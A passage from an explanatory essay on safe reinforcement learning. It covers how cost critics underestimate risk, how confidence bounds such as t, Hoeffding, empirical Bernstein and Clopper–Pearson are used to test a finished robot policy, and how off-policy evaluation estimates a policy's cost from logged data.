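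A stored state's similarity score falls quickly with distance, from 1 at distance 0 to 0.09 at distance 0.1 and 0.001 at distance 1. The robot would therefore receive an extra penalty close to places where it had recently entered a hazard zone, and almost none elsewhere. Gao and colleagues also limit how far each update can move the policy, so that the stored hazards remain relevant to the new policy.

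Step 4 requires the true value, which is unknown, so Gao and colleagues approximate it with the discounted cost along trajectories sampled from the current policy. The correction to the critic is therefore based on measured cost. This is a sensible use of measurements, because one cost total per run gives little guidance about individual actions, and a corrected critic can spread the information over many states. However, those trajectories can't serve as held-out data, because they have helped to train the policy.

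In the experiments, MICE's estimates were well above those of the unmodified algorithms, and the gap between MICE's estimates and the measured cost approached zero. Since step 4 pulls the critic towards measured cost, this result confirms that the correction works, but it doesn't show how much the memory contributes by itself. In another test that bears on this, Gao and colleagues replaced the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Rewards fell, and a constant of 5 led to more frequent violations than 3 did. A higher estimate therefore makes a policy safer only if it is higher in the right places.

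They also tried using the larger of two cost critics' predictions, much as TD3 uses the smaller of two value estimates to limit overestimation. On two driving tasks this reduced the underestimation of cost but did not eliminate it. They attribute the remainder to correlation between the two networks, and the shared data would suggest a similar correlation in CAL.

MICE comes with a proof that its critic converges to the true cost. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, a separate stored value for each state-action pair, and infinitely many visits to every pair. Neural networks do not learn this way. The proof also requires the added cost to vanish over time, so β is scaled by γⁿ at the nth update. With γ = 0.99, that factor is below 0.01 after 500 updates. The extra caution is therefore strongest early in training, and later the method relies on ordinary critic learning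 to estimate the cost accurately.

### Critics that overestimate by design

Earlier work than either of these methods also pushed cost estimates upwards. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) uses tasks in which the simulator reports only whether a catastrophic failure has occurred. The critic estimates the probability of failure, and an extra term in its training raises the estimate for actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the stored data, where the outcome is known.

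The critic also screens actions while the policy runs. The software samples an action, checks whether its estimated risk is below a threshold, and samples again if it isn't. In practice it draws up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. In five simulated domains, the method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures during training by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier approaches.

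Choosing the lowest of 100 estimates tends to select one that is too low, so the screening works against the upward push. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' theoretical limit on the failure probability depends on measurement as well as the critic. It includes a term for sampling error in the previous policy's measured failure rate, and the screening threshold also depends on that rate.

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, object that such critics raise the estimate almost everywhere. If every direction the robot could take has an estimated cost of about 40, the policy update has no information about which way leads out of danger. Their Uncertain Safety Critic tries to be cautious only where caution is needed. For each stored step, it calculates how strongly the critic's weights depend on that step, and treats strong dependence as a sign of uncertainty. It then applies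 the upward push in proportion to the logarithm of that uncertainty, and doubles it where the predicted cost is above average. (That is how the text describes the method. The printed formula has the opposite sign and would push the estimates for untried actions down.)

A second stage selects the steps where the critic's estimates are most uncertain and assigns each an artificial cost. This is the average of the recorded costs of nearby steps with low uncertainty, with closer steps counting for more. Training then moves the critic's estimates towards these artificial costs by limited amounts. The method assumes that cost changes smoothly from place to place, so a narrow hazard between two well-travelled safe areas will be assigned a cost close to zero.

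Bethell and colleagues report about 40 per cent fewer safety violations and about 83 per cent less error in the cost gradient, but both figures depend on the baselines used for comparison. The table shows each method's average cost per episode during training, over five runs. DDPG is the underlying algorithm without any safety mechanism.

| Task | Budget | DDPG | Standard critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
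| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CarGoal1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5 | 5.36 | 5.65 | 5.28 | 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5 | 9.50 | 5.96 | 5.57 | 6.02 |
| CarButton2 | 5 | 10.30 | 4.04 | 6.49 | 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5 | 8.19 | 3.18 | 3.91 | 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 21.82 | 0.32 | 2.71 | 0.20 |

In a conference abstract with the same title, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) specify that the reduction of nearly 40 per cent is relative to DDPG on CarButton1. The cost there fell from 9.50 to about 6.0, still over the budget of 5 and slightly higher than with either of the other two critics. The Uncertain Safety Critic kept the average cost within budget on two of the six tasks. Its advantage is clearer when reward is included. On CarButton2, the policy trained with the standard critic had the lowest cost of the four but earned about a third of the reward. In ten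 test runs it never pressed the right button, while the policy trained with the Uncertain Safety Critic succeeded in all ten.

The 83 per cent reduction in gradient error comes from CarGoal2 alone, where the error fell from 0.58 with a standard critic to 0.10. The gradient is how the predicted cost changes from one place to the next, and an accurate gradient helps the policy steer around hazards. But a uniform error in the predicted cost leaves the gradient unchanged, so the predicted total could still be wrong.

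Bethell and colleagues also ran each finished policy ten times. On CarGoal2, the policy trained with their critic had an average cost of 5.05 in training, close to the budget of 5, and 20.3 in the ten runs, about four times the budget. However, the two averages may be in different units. The task description sets the cost of touching a hazard at 0.2, but the ten-run totals for the driving tasks are all whole numbers, as they would be if each contact counted as 1. If so, 20.3 would be about 4.1 on the training scale, which is within budget.

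Ten runs are also very few. On CarGoal1, the average cost was 0.70 with a spread of 2.10, and the conservative critic's policy had an average of 2.00 with a spread of 6.00. If costs are whole numbers and the spread is a standard deviation, the first result means that nine runs had no cost and one had a cost of 7. The second fits nine runs with no cost and one with a cost of 20. The apparent difference between the two methods would then depend on one run from each.

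### What a better critic can settle

The best argument for repairing the critic is that it reduces harm during training. Testing the finished policy comes too late to prevent a robot's collisions while it learns. Gao and colleagues report that MICE stayed within its constraint throughout training on the speed-limited running tasks. On the same tasks, CAL's training episodes moved steadily closer to the limit, with smaller swings. A repaired critic should also produce finished policies that are more likely to pass a test, so fewer candidates fail and less training has to be repeated.

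A safety margin cannot replace the test. Suppose a critic with a margin estimates 24 units against a budget of 25. If the margin has lifted the estimate 4 units above the truth, the policy costs 20 and is feasible. If all the critics share an error that outweighs the margin, the policy may cost 28. The estimate is 24 in both cases, so only running the policy can distinguish them. Wu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues also established that their repairs worked by comparing the repaired critics with measured episodes. A repair that works on one task may not work on another, as CAL's early estimates on PointButton2 show.

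The agreement between the two sets of gap measurements is encouraging, but it comes from a narrow range of tasks. Wu and colleagues show the SAC-Lag gap on two tasks. The later experiments mostly use the same two families of simulated tasks, driving among hazards and running below a speed limit, so they add more algorithms than kinds of problem. The researchers also chose some settings task by task. CAL's k is 0.8 on one task and 0.5 on the others, and its b ranges from 10 to 1,000. An operator with a new robot would have to either measure the true cost or choose these values without knowing it.

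Because the simulator also supplies the cost, these experiments test only whether a critic predicts the recorded cost, not whether that record captures the harm. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real costs may be noisy, unlike those in their simulator. They suggest storing a state when its expected future cost exceeds a threshold, so that one faulty reading matters less. That would help with random errors, but not with a hazard that the sensors always miss, such as the strip left off the warehouse map, because the robot's visits there would never be stored in MICE's memory.

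## Running the finished policy on fresh episodes

Fresh runs of the finished warehouse robot give an average cost that doesn't depend on the critic, but that average can be above or below the true expected cost. A safety test therefore compares the budget with an upper confidence bound, which is calculated from the runs and lies above the true expected cost with a stated probability, such as 95 per cent.

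The steps have to happen in order:

1. The operator writes down the constraint, the accepted error rate and the number of runs. For the robot, that could be an average of at most 25 hazard steps per run, at most a 5 per cent chance that an over-budget policy passes, and 400 runs.
2. The operator freezes the policy.
3. For each run, the software draws a new starting position, shelf layout and pattern of forklift traffic at random from the conditions the robot will meet in service.
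4. The robot completes the run, and the software records the cost that actually occurred.
5. After the last run, the operator calculates the upper bound.
6. The robot goes into service if the bound is at most 25, and stays out of service otherwise.

Freezing the policy means fixing everything that influences its actions, not just the network's weights. Many policies rescale their sensor readings with running averages, which must stop changing. Any random exploration should match what the robot will do in service. A safety filter also counts as part of the policy. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained a simulated quadrotor with a filter that changes each command as little as necessary to keep a safe recovery possible. The quadrotor stayed below its ceiling in every test episode with the filter, but no episode was safe when they removed it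 after training.

The usual formulas also assume that runs are independent, which may not hold for 400 runs over 20 days because runs on the same day share the same floor, lighting and staff. If the runs were independent with a standard deviation of 20, daily averages of 20 runs each would have a standard deviation of about 4.5. If the daily averages actually have a standard deviation of 9.8, the operator should treat the data as 20 observations instead of 400. With an overall average of 22, this raises the bound from 23.6 to 25.8, and the robot fails.

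A policy may fail the test only because the operator made too few runs, so a failure doesn't show that the policy is over budget. The algorithm in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) returns UNRESOLVED when a candidate fails.

### Calculating the bound

Suppose the test runs average 22 units with a standard deviation of 20. The most familiar bound uses Student's t distribution:

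average + t × s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the recorded costs, n is the number of runs, and t is about 1.66 for 100 runs and 1.65 for 400, at 95 per cent confidence. With 100 runs, the bound is 25.3 and the robot fails. With 400 runs and the same average, it is 23.6 and the robot passes.

The calculation also helps to plan the test. A policy whose true average is 22 has roughly a 44 per cent chance of passing with 100 runs and a 91 per cent chance with 400. If the designers leave more room below the budget, the policy can pass with fewer runs. An observed average of 22 needs 123 runs to pass, whereas an observed average of 20 needs only about 46.

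The t bound works well when the average over many runs roughly follows a normal distribution. Rare runs with very high costs can make that approximation inaccurate. Suppose a normal run has a cost of about 18, but in one run out of a hundred the robot jams in a hazard zone for all 1,000 steps. The true average is 27.8, which is over budget. In 100 test runs, there is a 37 per cent chance of seeing no jam, in which case the bound is around 19 and the policy passes. The operator intended to pass such a policy at most 5 per cent of the time. With 400 runs, the chance of a false pass is still about 9 per cent, because the policy passes if it jams once or not at all.

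Hoeffding's bound avoids the problem by assuming only that every run's cost lies in a known range, from 0 to b:

average + b√(ln(1/δ)/2n),

where δ is the accepted error rate, here 0.05. The robot can't spend more than 1,000 steps in the zones, so b is 1,000. With 100 runs the formula adds 122 units to the average, which gives a bound of 144. The addition is so large because the formula allows for the worst possible distribution, in which every run costs either nothing or 1,000. To bring it down to 3 units, the operator would need about 166,000 runs, or three years of continuous driving at ten minutes per run.

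The empirical Bernstein bound also requires a known range, but it uses the variation in the recorded costs:

average + s√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 7b ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The middle term resembles the margin in the t bound. The last term allows for rare, high-cost runs that the sample may have missed. It dominates in small tests but shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of runs, faster than Hoeffding's margin, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of that number.

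The table gives all three bounds for an average of 22 and a standard deviation of 20. The robot passes wherever the bound is 25 or lower.

| Runs | t | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 25.3 | 114.4 | 144.4 |
| 400 | 23.6 | 46.3 | 83.2 |
| 1,000 | 23.0 | 32.3 | 60.7 |
| 10,000 | 22.3 | 23.4 | 34.2 |

Empirical Bernstein needs about 4,000 runs to pass this robot. If the operator fits a mechanical cut-out that ends every run after 200 hazard steps, b falls to 200 and about 1,200 runs are enough. The cut-out must also be there in service. b has to be an enforced limit, because using the highest cost seen so far would bring back the problem with the t bound. For a robot that can jam, I would therefore rely on the t bound only after engineers had ruled out extreme runs.

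The acceptance test in *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of bound can matter. It was designed for buyers who receive a policy from a vendor and can't inspect its training. GS, Ravi and colleagues ran each policy for 10,000 simulated episodes in every test condition and used Hoeffding bounds for average cost and reward. One policy, which drives between goals, had an average reward of 21.7 in these episodes, but the guaranteed minimum for its true average was −278. The Hoeffding margin on cost was 15 units. For a policy controlling a four-legged robot, no episode cost more than 100 units, and empirical Bernstein would have given a margin below 3 at the same confidence, even with the range left at 1,000.

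Some constraints limit how often bad runs happen instead of the average cost. Each run then either violates the limit or doesn't, and the Clopper–Pearson bound applies. It is the highest violation rate at which seeing so few violations would still have a 5 per cent chance. If none of 100 runs is a violation, the bound p satisfies

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05,

which gives p = 3 per cent. A hundred clean runs are therefore compatible with a violation on every thirty-fourth run. An operator who used a normal approximation here would get a standard deviation of zero and a bound of zero, which is absurd. GS and colleagues reject that approximation because it is unreliable for rates near 0 or 1.

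They also worked out how many episodes a buyer needs to run to show, with 90 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is at most 5 per cent. With no failures, 45 episodes are enough. One failure raises the number to 77, ten to 306, and fifty to 1,202. With fifty failures the observed failure rate is 4.2 per cent, so the policy passes although it fails fairly regularly.

### Average cost and the chance of a bad run

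A chance constraint limits the probability that the total cost of a single run exceeds a set amount. Passing a test of average cost doesn't show that a chance constraint holds, or vice versa.

A robot that spends 24 steps in the hazard zones on every run is within its average budget of 25, but it would break a rule that at most 5 per cent of runs may exceed 20 steps. Another robot might avoid the zones on 96 runs out of 100 and get stuck in them for 1,000 steps on the other four. It would satisfy a rule that at most 5 per cent of runs may exceed 100 steps, but its average of 40 steps would be over the budget.

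Something similar happened with the four-legged robot in the experiments by GS and colleagues. They trained it with the TRPO-Lagrangian algorithm and an average-cost limit of 25, but their test measures the failure rate instead of the average cost. An episode fails if the robot doesn't complete its task or if the cost exceeds 100, and the policy passes if the upper bound on the failure rate is at most 5 per cent. In 10,000 episodes without added noise, no episode cost more than 100 and the policy passed easily. But the average cost was 29.8. With no episode above 100, the standard deviation was at most about 46 and the standard error was below 0.5, so the policy's true average cost was almost certainly above the training limit.

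They also repeated the calculation with different limits on an episode's cost. Under small adversarial disturbances, the upper bounds on the failure rate averaged 3 per cent at a limit of 100, 38 per cent at 50, and 80 per cent at 25. A policy whose cost averages exactly 25 may exceed 25 on half of its episodes or more, so the 80 per cent figure does not by itself show that training failed.

A strict enough limit on the average cost can guarantee a low chance of bad runs. Costs are never negative, so by Markov's inequality, if the average is at most δ times some threshold, at most a fraction δ of runs can exceed that threshold. To guarantee in this way that at most 5 per cent of runs exceed 200 steps, the robot's average would have to be at most 10. Many policies that satisfy the chance constraint would have a higher average than that.

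Lu and Yi used two simulations to measure how much reward is lost when the strict average replaces the chance constraint, and the loss depended on the task. In an artificial task with a series of safe and risky choices, policies that had to satisfy the strict average earned 3.91 on average, compared with 4.40 for the best policy under the chance constraint. In a task that controls a battery on an electricity network, the figures were 4.455 and 4.464.

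They also tested a policy directly against the chance constraint. In the artificial task, each of eight decisions offers a safe action or a better-paid risky one, and the risky action has a chance of between 1.4 and 4 per cent of leading to a bad state. The bad state is the only source of cost. The constraint allows at most 13 per cent of runs to have a discounted cost above 0.5. The test went as follows:

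- Training used 168 million simulated runs and aimed for a violation rate of at most 12.3 per cent, stricter than the actual limit.
- A random draw picked one of the 250,000 policies that training had produced.
- That policy then completed 602,267 new runs, and 12.617 per cent of them violated the limit.
- Adding a margin of 0.175 percentage points gave an upper bound of 12.792 per cent. This is below 13, so the policy passed.

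In this small simulation, Lu and Yi could also calculate the policy's true violation rate, which was 12.601 per cent. The policy missed its training target but still satisfied the real constraint, because the target was stricter than the constraint.

The number of runs comes from Hoeffding's formula with b = 1, since each run counts as 0 or 1. A margin of 0.00175 with an error rate of 2.5 per cent requires ln(40)/(2 × 0.00175²) runs, or 602,267. The test needed this many runs because the policy was less than half a percentage point from the limit. If the limit had been 20 per cent, a margin of seven percentage points would have been enough, which requires fewer than 400 runs.

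### Choosing a checkpoint

Lu and Yi picked their candidate at random, but most developers would rather keep the best one. Training usually leaves checkpoints (copies of the policy saved at intervals), and a developer can run each one a few times to see which is safest.

Suppose there are twenty checkpoints, each with a true average cost of 28 per run and a standard deviation of 20, and each completes ten runs. Each checkpoint's measured average has a standard error of 6.3, so the lowest of the twenty will be about 16, which would seem far below the budget of 25. Every run recorded its true cost, but the minimum of the noisy averages is still too low, for the same reason as with a critic. With 100 runs per checkpoint, the effect is smaller, but the lowest average would still be around 24.3.

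Confidence bounds don't solve the problem if the developer calculates a separate 95 per cent bound for each checkpoint and releases any that passes. If there are twenty checkpoints, all just over budget, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent.

A separate final test solves the problem with fewer runs. The developer chooses a checkpoint using the ten runs of each, discards those scores, and runs the chosen checkpoint on 400 new episodes. Luck in the selection runs doesn't affect the new scores, and the procedure takes 600 runs in total.

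Alternatively, the developer can split the error rate across the twenty checkpoints, giving each 0.25 per cent to keep the total chance of a false pass at 5 per cent. With 400 runs and an average of 22, the t bound rises from 23.6 to 24.8, so a good checkpoint can still pass. But testing all twenty this way takes 8,000 runs. Splitting makes more sense when several policies need a verdict, or when a single policy has to pass under several conditions.

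GS and colleagues split their 10 per cent error rate over nine combinations of sensor and motor noise, which seems to have decided the result in one case. Their TRPO-Lagrangian policy for a simulated car failed in 4.60 per cent of 10,000 episodes without noise. The upper bound on its failure rate was 5.10 per cent, just above the permitted 5 per cent. Without the split, the bound would have been about 4.9 per cent, and the policy would have passed.

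However, they apply the split to each policy separately. If a buyer tests four vendors' policies, all of them unfit, and accepts one that passes, the chance of accepting an unfit policy could be as high as 40 per cent. To keep the overall error rate at 10 per cent, the buyer would have to allow each policy an error rate of only 2.5 per cent and divide that among its test conditions.

A test can also lose its independence gradually. A developer whose robot fails may retrain it and repeat the test on the same layouts until some version does well on them. The layouts have then become part of training. Using new layouts for each attempt prevents this, but every attempt is still another chance to pass by luck. If the number of attempts isn't known in advance, the developer can limit the chance of passing by luck to 2.5 per cent on the first attempt, 1.25 per cent on the second, and half the previous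 limit on each later attempt. The total chance then stays below 5 per cent.

Extending a test that narrowly failed is another form of reuse. An operator who checks the bound after 100, 200, 300 and 400 runs and stops at the first pass has four chances to pass by luck. This procedure is valid if the operator plans the four checks before the first run and divides the error rate by four.

### What published evaluations report

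Researchers in safe reinforcement learning usually report costs measured by running the finished policy, but they differ in how many episodes they use and whether they allow for sampling error.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) present a collection of simulated robot tasks that run on graphics processors. They call a final policy safe if its average cost over 128 episodes is below 25, but give no confidence bound for the individual policy. If episode costs had a standard deviation of 20, a policy with a true average of 26 would count as safe 29 per cent of the time. Their formal constraint also limits the discounted cost from every starting state, whereas the evaluation averages undiscounted costs over the sampled starts.

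| Evaluation | New episodes per policy | Requirement | Allowance for sampling error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tomilin and colleagues | 128 | Average cost below 25 | Intervals across training runs, none for one policy |
| Yun and colleagues | 1,000 | No violation during an episode | Intervals across training runs, none for one policy |
| GS and colleagues | 10,000 per condition | At most 5% of episodes fail | Clopper–Pearson bound at 90%, split over nine conditions |
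| Lu and Yi | 602,267 | At most 13% of runs over the cost limit | Fixed margin of 0.175 percentage points |

These numbers don't show which studies are better, because most of the studies address different questions. Tomilin and colleagues and Yun and colleagues compare training methods, which requires several training runs per method. A buyer evaluating one particular policy needs many episodes of that policy.

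Yun and colleagues trained each method ten times on a lane-keeping task and tested every policy on 1,000 episodes. With SAC-Lagrangian, 30 per cent of all episodes were safe, but the ten policies differed so much that the 95 per cent interval for a typical policy ran from 0 to 67 per cent. Testing one policy on a thousand more episodes would hardly have narrowed that interval. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight algorithms twenty times on each of eight tasks to see how many training runs a comparison needs. On average, the 95 per cent interval on the final score extended about 90 per cent of the mean to either side with two training runs, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. On two tasks it was narrower with three runs than with twenty, because the first three happened to agree.

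Averages across training runs can also hide a dangerous policy. If nine policies each incur a cost of 15 units per episode and a tenth incurs 100, the average is 23.5. That meets a limit of 25, even though the tenth policy incurs four times the limit. Anyone who plans to release a single policy therefore has to test that policy.

Yun and colleagues' own method has a proof of safety that assumes the designers know the equations governing the vehicle's motion. It had no violations in 10,000 lane-keeping episodes. A standard algorithm with a heavy penalty for violations and no safety proof also had none, though it followed the intended path much less closely. For any one of the ten policies, 1,000 episodes without a violation show with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is below 0.3 per cent, but not that it is zero. On the quadrotor task, the penalty method occasionally broke the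 limit, though 99.9 per cent of its episodes were safe.

Yun and colleagues also report the worst violation, which is useful because the share of safe episodes doesn't show how severe the violations were. The quadrotor trained with the penalty method exceeded its ceiling by at most 4 millimetres. In the lane-keeping task, a vehicle trained with CPO left its permitted strip by 77 metres. It would also help to report how the cost is spread within an episode. Twenty-five one-step visits to a forklift strip have the same total cost as one 25-step stop there, but the stop may be far more dangerous.

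A robot can keep its cost low by doing very little, such as never leaving its charging station, so GS and colleagues also count an episode as a failure if the robot doesn't complete its task. Their PPO-Lagrangian car exceeded the cost limit in only 3.7 per cent of episodes and would have passed on safety alone, but it failed to complete the task in 10.1 per cent, which brought the combined failure rate to 13.7 per cent. Combining the two rates makes sense for a buyer, but the separate rates should also be reported because a stalled robot and a collision need different repairs.

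Costs during training need their own measure. Ray and colleagues' cost rate can hide wide swings, which Tomilin and colleagues avoid by counting only the excess above the budget. They subtract the budget of 25 from the policy's cost at each point in training, counting negative results as zero, then average the results over training and divide by 25. A score of 0.5 means the excess averaged 12.5 units. On a task where a simulated humanoid has to obey a speed limit, three of the four methods they scored went over budget during training, although all four were within it at the end. One of the three, P3O, had an average excess larger than the budget itself.

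### Conditions outside the test

A confidence bound applies only to the conditions from which the operator drew the test runs. In experiments by GS and colleagues, a simulated robot that drives between goals failed in 2.9 per cent of 10,000 episodes, with an upper bound of 3.3 per cent. When they added modest random noise to its sensor readings, the failure rate rose to 38.9 per cent. Noise in the motor commands alone made almost no difference.

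Most of the additional failures were uncompleted tasks, but the share of episodes with a cost above 100 also rose, from 2.1 to 11.2 per cent. The average cost rose only from 29.3 to 31.8, so an operator who monitored the average would have noticed little change.

The bound of 3.3 per cent was valid for episodes with clean sensors. Another million of those episodes would have made it more precise but no more relevant to episodes with noisy sensors. The remedy is to list the conditions the policy may meet, test it in each, and limit its use to those where it passed. GS and colleagues call this permitted region the operational design domain. Whoever draws up the list can still overlook a condition, such as a new floor coating in a warehouse, or forklift drivers who learn that the robot always gives way and start to cut in front of it.

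Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein and Clopper–Pearson bounds account for the chance that a sample misses a rare condition, but only if the test could have sampled that condition. Suppose one run in a thousand takes place during a sensor fault. If the test draws 400 runs from the full range of service conditions, there is a 67 per cent chance that none includes a fault, and the bounds allow for this. If the operator repairs every sensor before the test begins, the bounds do not account for sensor faults.

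Nor does any of these bounds cover harm that the cost record misses, such as visits to the strip left off the warehouse map.

### Harm during the test

With a physical robot, the test runs may injure someone or damage equipment. The operator has to weigh that against the harm from releasing an unsafe policy without a test. If the robot's true average is 28 steps in hazard zones per run, a test of 400 runs involves about 11,200 such steps. A fleet that makes 1,000 runs a week with the same policy would exceed that total in three days and keep adding to it.

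To make the test less dangerous, testers can also screen out the worst policies in a simulator, then use empty forklifts or foam obstacles for the first physical runs. Slowing the robot down for safety changes its behavior, so those runs are no evidence about the policy at full speed.

A supervisor with a stop button can prevent most serious accidents. The operator must still count the interrupted runs, because these would probably have had the highest costs. The cautious rule is to record each one at the highest possible cost, or as a violation if the test counts violations. A policy that would have recovered on its own may then fail, but no policy will pass because the supervisor rescued it.

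The operator can also stop testing as soon as the policy can no longer pass. Under the earlier plan, which allows one failure in 77 episodes, a second failure means rejection, so a policy that fails half of its runs would be rejected after about four episodes. Stopping early this way doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it can only end in rejection.

None of these precautions is enough where a single failure would be unacceptable, as it could be with a policy that sets drug doses. The operator then needs evidence about the new policy before the policy first acts, and the only records available are of decisions that the new policy did not make.

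## Logged data: testing a policy that cannot be run

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's cost from data that another policy collected. For example, a hospital considering a new rule for insulin doses could use patient records from the current rule to test the new one before any patient receives a dose from it. But the records show only the results of the doses that patients received, not how they would have responded to different doses. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, contrast off-policy evaluation with testing a classifier, where it is enough to run stored examples through the classifier and count its errors.

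### Reweighting the logged runs

Importance weighting counts a logged run more heavily if the new policy would have produced it more often than the old one did. For a run with states s_0, s_1, … and actions a_0, a_1, …, the weight is

w = [π(a_0|s_0) / π_log(a_0|s_0)] × [π(a_1|s_1) / π_log(a_1|s_1)] × …

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in state s, and π_log(a|s) is the same probability for the policy that collected the log. With n runs, whose total costs were C_1 to C_n, the estimate is

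Ĵ = (w_1C_1 + w_2C_2 + … + w_nC_n) / n.

The probability of a run also depends on how the environment responds to each action. The probabilities of those responses are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio, and the engineer needs no model of the warehouse or the patient.

Suppose the warehouse robot meets one crossing per run, where the shortcut has a cost of 40 units and the detour has a cost of 10. The old policy took the shortcut with 10 per cent probability, and did so in 10 of 100 logged runs. The new policy would take it half the time. Each shortcut run therefore has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each detour run has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The average of the weighted costs is 25 units per run, which equals the new policy's expected cost, compared with an average of 13 for the old policy.

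Longer runs are much harder because the ratios multiply. A run in which the robot takes the shortcut at all ten crossings has a weight of 5^10, or about 9.8 million. The old policy produces such a run once in ten billion runs, and the new policy about once in a thousand.

Less extreme runs can also spoil the estimate. Suppose each shortcut now costs 6 units and detours cost nothing, so the new policy averages 30 units against a budget of 25. The new policy takes at least five shortcuts on 62 per cent of its runs, but the old policy does so on only about one run in 600. A log of 400 runs has a 52 per cent chance of containing no such run. Then the estimate averages 7.6 units, and the new policy appears to be well within budget. The method is still unbiased, because occasional logs give enormous estimates that bring the average across logs up to 30, but an operator usually has only one log.

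Confidence bounds don't make the estimate reliable. The t bound relies on the spread of the weighted costs in the sample, which is misleadingly small when the heavily weighted runs are missing. Hoeffding's bound has to allow for a weighted cost of up to 586 million, so with 400 runs it would add about 36 million units to the estimate. By a common rule of thumb based on the average squared weight, 27,000 of these logged runs are about as informative as one fresh run.

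The engineer can at least make such errors overestimate the cost, which is safer than underestimating it. No run in this example can have a cost above 60 units, so the engineer can apply the weights to 60 − C instead of C, the run's cost, and subtract the weighted average from 60. This estimate has the same average over many logs as the original one, but missing runs now push it up. In logs without any run of five or more shortcuts, it averages 45 units instead of 7.6, and the policy fails the test. The engineer can also check the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is about 0.38 in those logs.

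### Fitted Q evaluation

Le and colleagues describe importance weighting as unbiased but often high in variance. Methods that fit a model to the records have much lower variance but can be biased. Doubly robust methods start from the fitted model's predictions and use the weighted records to correct them.

Fitted Q evaluation, which Le and colleagues introduced, belongs to the model-fitting group. It trains a new cost critic for a policy that no longer changes:

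1. The software gives a network arbitrary starting weights.
2. For every logged step, it computes the target c + γQ̂(s′, π(s′)), where π(s′) is the action the new policy would take in the next state.
3. It trains the network to predict these targets from the logged state and action.
4. It returns to step 2 with the newly fitted network, and repeats this for a set number of rounds.
5. It averages the final predictions over the starting states, using the new policy's choice of action in each.

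Each round carries the predicted cost one step further back along the robot's path. Suppose the robot goes from the depot to an aisle and then into a hazard strip, where it incurs one unit of cost. If the network initially predicts zero everywhere and γ is 0.99, it predicts a cost of 1 at the strip after one round, 0.99 in the aisle after two, and 0.98 at the depot after three.

Because the method works step by step, it can combine parts of different runs. The log with ten crossings may have no run with five shortcuts, but its 400 runs contain about 400 shortcuts, which is plenty for estimating the cost of one. The method assumes, however, that the recorded state includes everything relevant. If forklift drivers become less patient with each shortcut and the state doesn't include the number of shortcuts so far, the critic will underestimate the cost of a run with many shortcuts.

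### A second critic fitted to the same records

A second critic is independent of the first only if it is fitted to logged runs that training never used. Le and colleagues' algorithm learns and evaluates each policy on the same dataset, so records that made a dangerous route look low-cost during training will make it look low-cost again in the evaluation, even if the second critic starts from different weights.

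O3SRL (2025), another method for learning from logged data, avoids off-policy evaluation during training, so evaluation errors can't distort training. The operator still needs other data to estimate the finished policy's cost.

### Constraining an upper bound during training

A safety margin on the estimate can reduce violations even when the data are not separate. *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) compared training with and without such a margin. For each state and action, the method learns a ratio w(s, a), which is how often the new policy would be in that state and take that action, divided by how often the combination occurs in the log. Averaging w × c over the logged steps gives the estimated cost per step. The method weights each step by a single ratio instead of a product of ratios over the whole run.

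The plain version of the method keeps this estimate within the limit, while the full version keeps an upper bound within the limit. The software computes the bound by giving costly records more weight to make the estimate as high as possible, while keeping the reweighted log within a set distance, ε, of the original.

Lee and colleagues generated 10,000 small random problems with a cost limit of 0.1 and gave each method logs of 10 to 2,000 runs. When the logged policy had a cost of 0.09, the full version kept to the limit much more strictly than the plain one. When the logged policy broke the limit, with a cost of 0.11, the plain version violated it severely and only the full version generally met it.

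A similar difference appeared on simulated walking and control tasks, where 80 per cent of the logged runs satisfied the constraint. The plain version often exceeded the limit, and the full version did so less often. Each result averages only five training runs per task. But the two versions differ only in the cost estimate they constrain, so the comparison is good evidence that the plain version's estimates were too low.

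The upper bound can't also serve as a final test, because the software computes it from the same records used to train the policy. Lee and colleagues also treat ε as a setting to choose, and larger values make the policy more cautious. An earlier method, CoinDICE, has a formula for ε that gives a stated confidence level when the log is large. But that formula is for evaluating a given policy, and here the policy depends on the log.

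### Splitting the log and testing one candidate

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, build a safety test into the learning algorithm itself. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the data, a(D) is the solution the algorithm returns, and g measures undesirable behaviour, with positive values being unacceptable. For the robot, g would be the policy's true expected cost minus the budget. The probability describes the algorithm, because any particular policy is either within budget or not. Over many possible logs, the algorithm may return an over-budget policy at most a fraction δ of the time.

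Their basic design has four steps:

1. The software splits the data into two parts.
2. Using only the first part, it chooses one candidate that should perform well and that it predicts will pass the test.
3. Using only the second part, it calculates an upper confidence bound on the candidate's undesirable behaviour.
4. It returns the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

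The prediction in step 2 matters because a candidate right at the limit would almost always fail.

The split serves the same purpose as testing a chosen checkpoint on new episodes. Thomas and colleagues calculate that without the split, an algorithm that searches for any solution that passes on the available data can return an unsafe one with probability as high as δ times the number of solutions.

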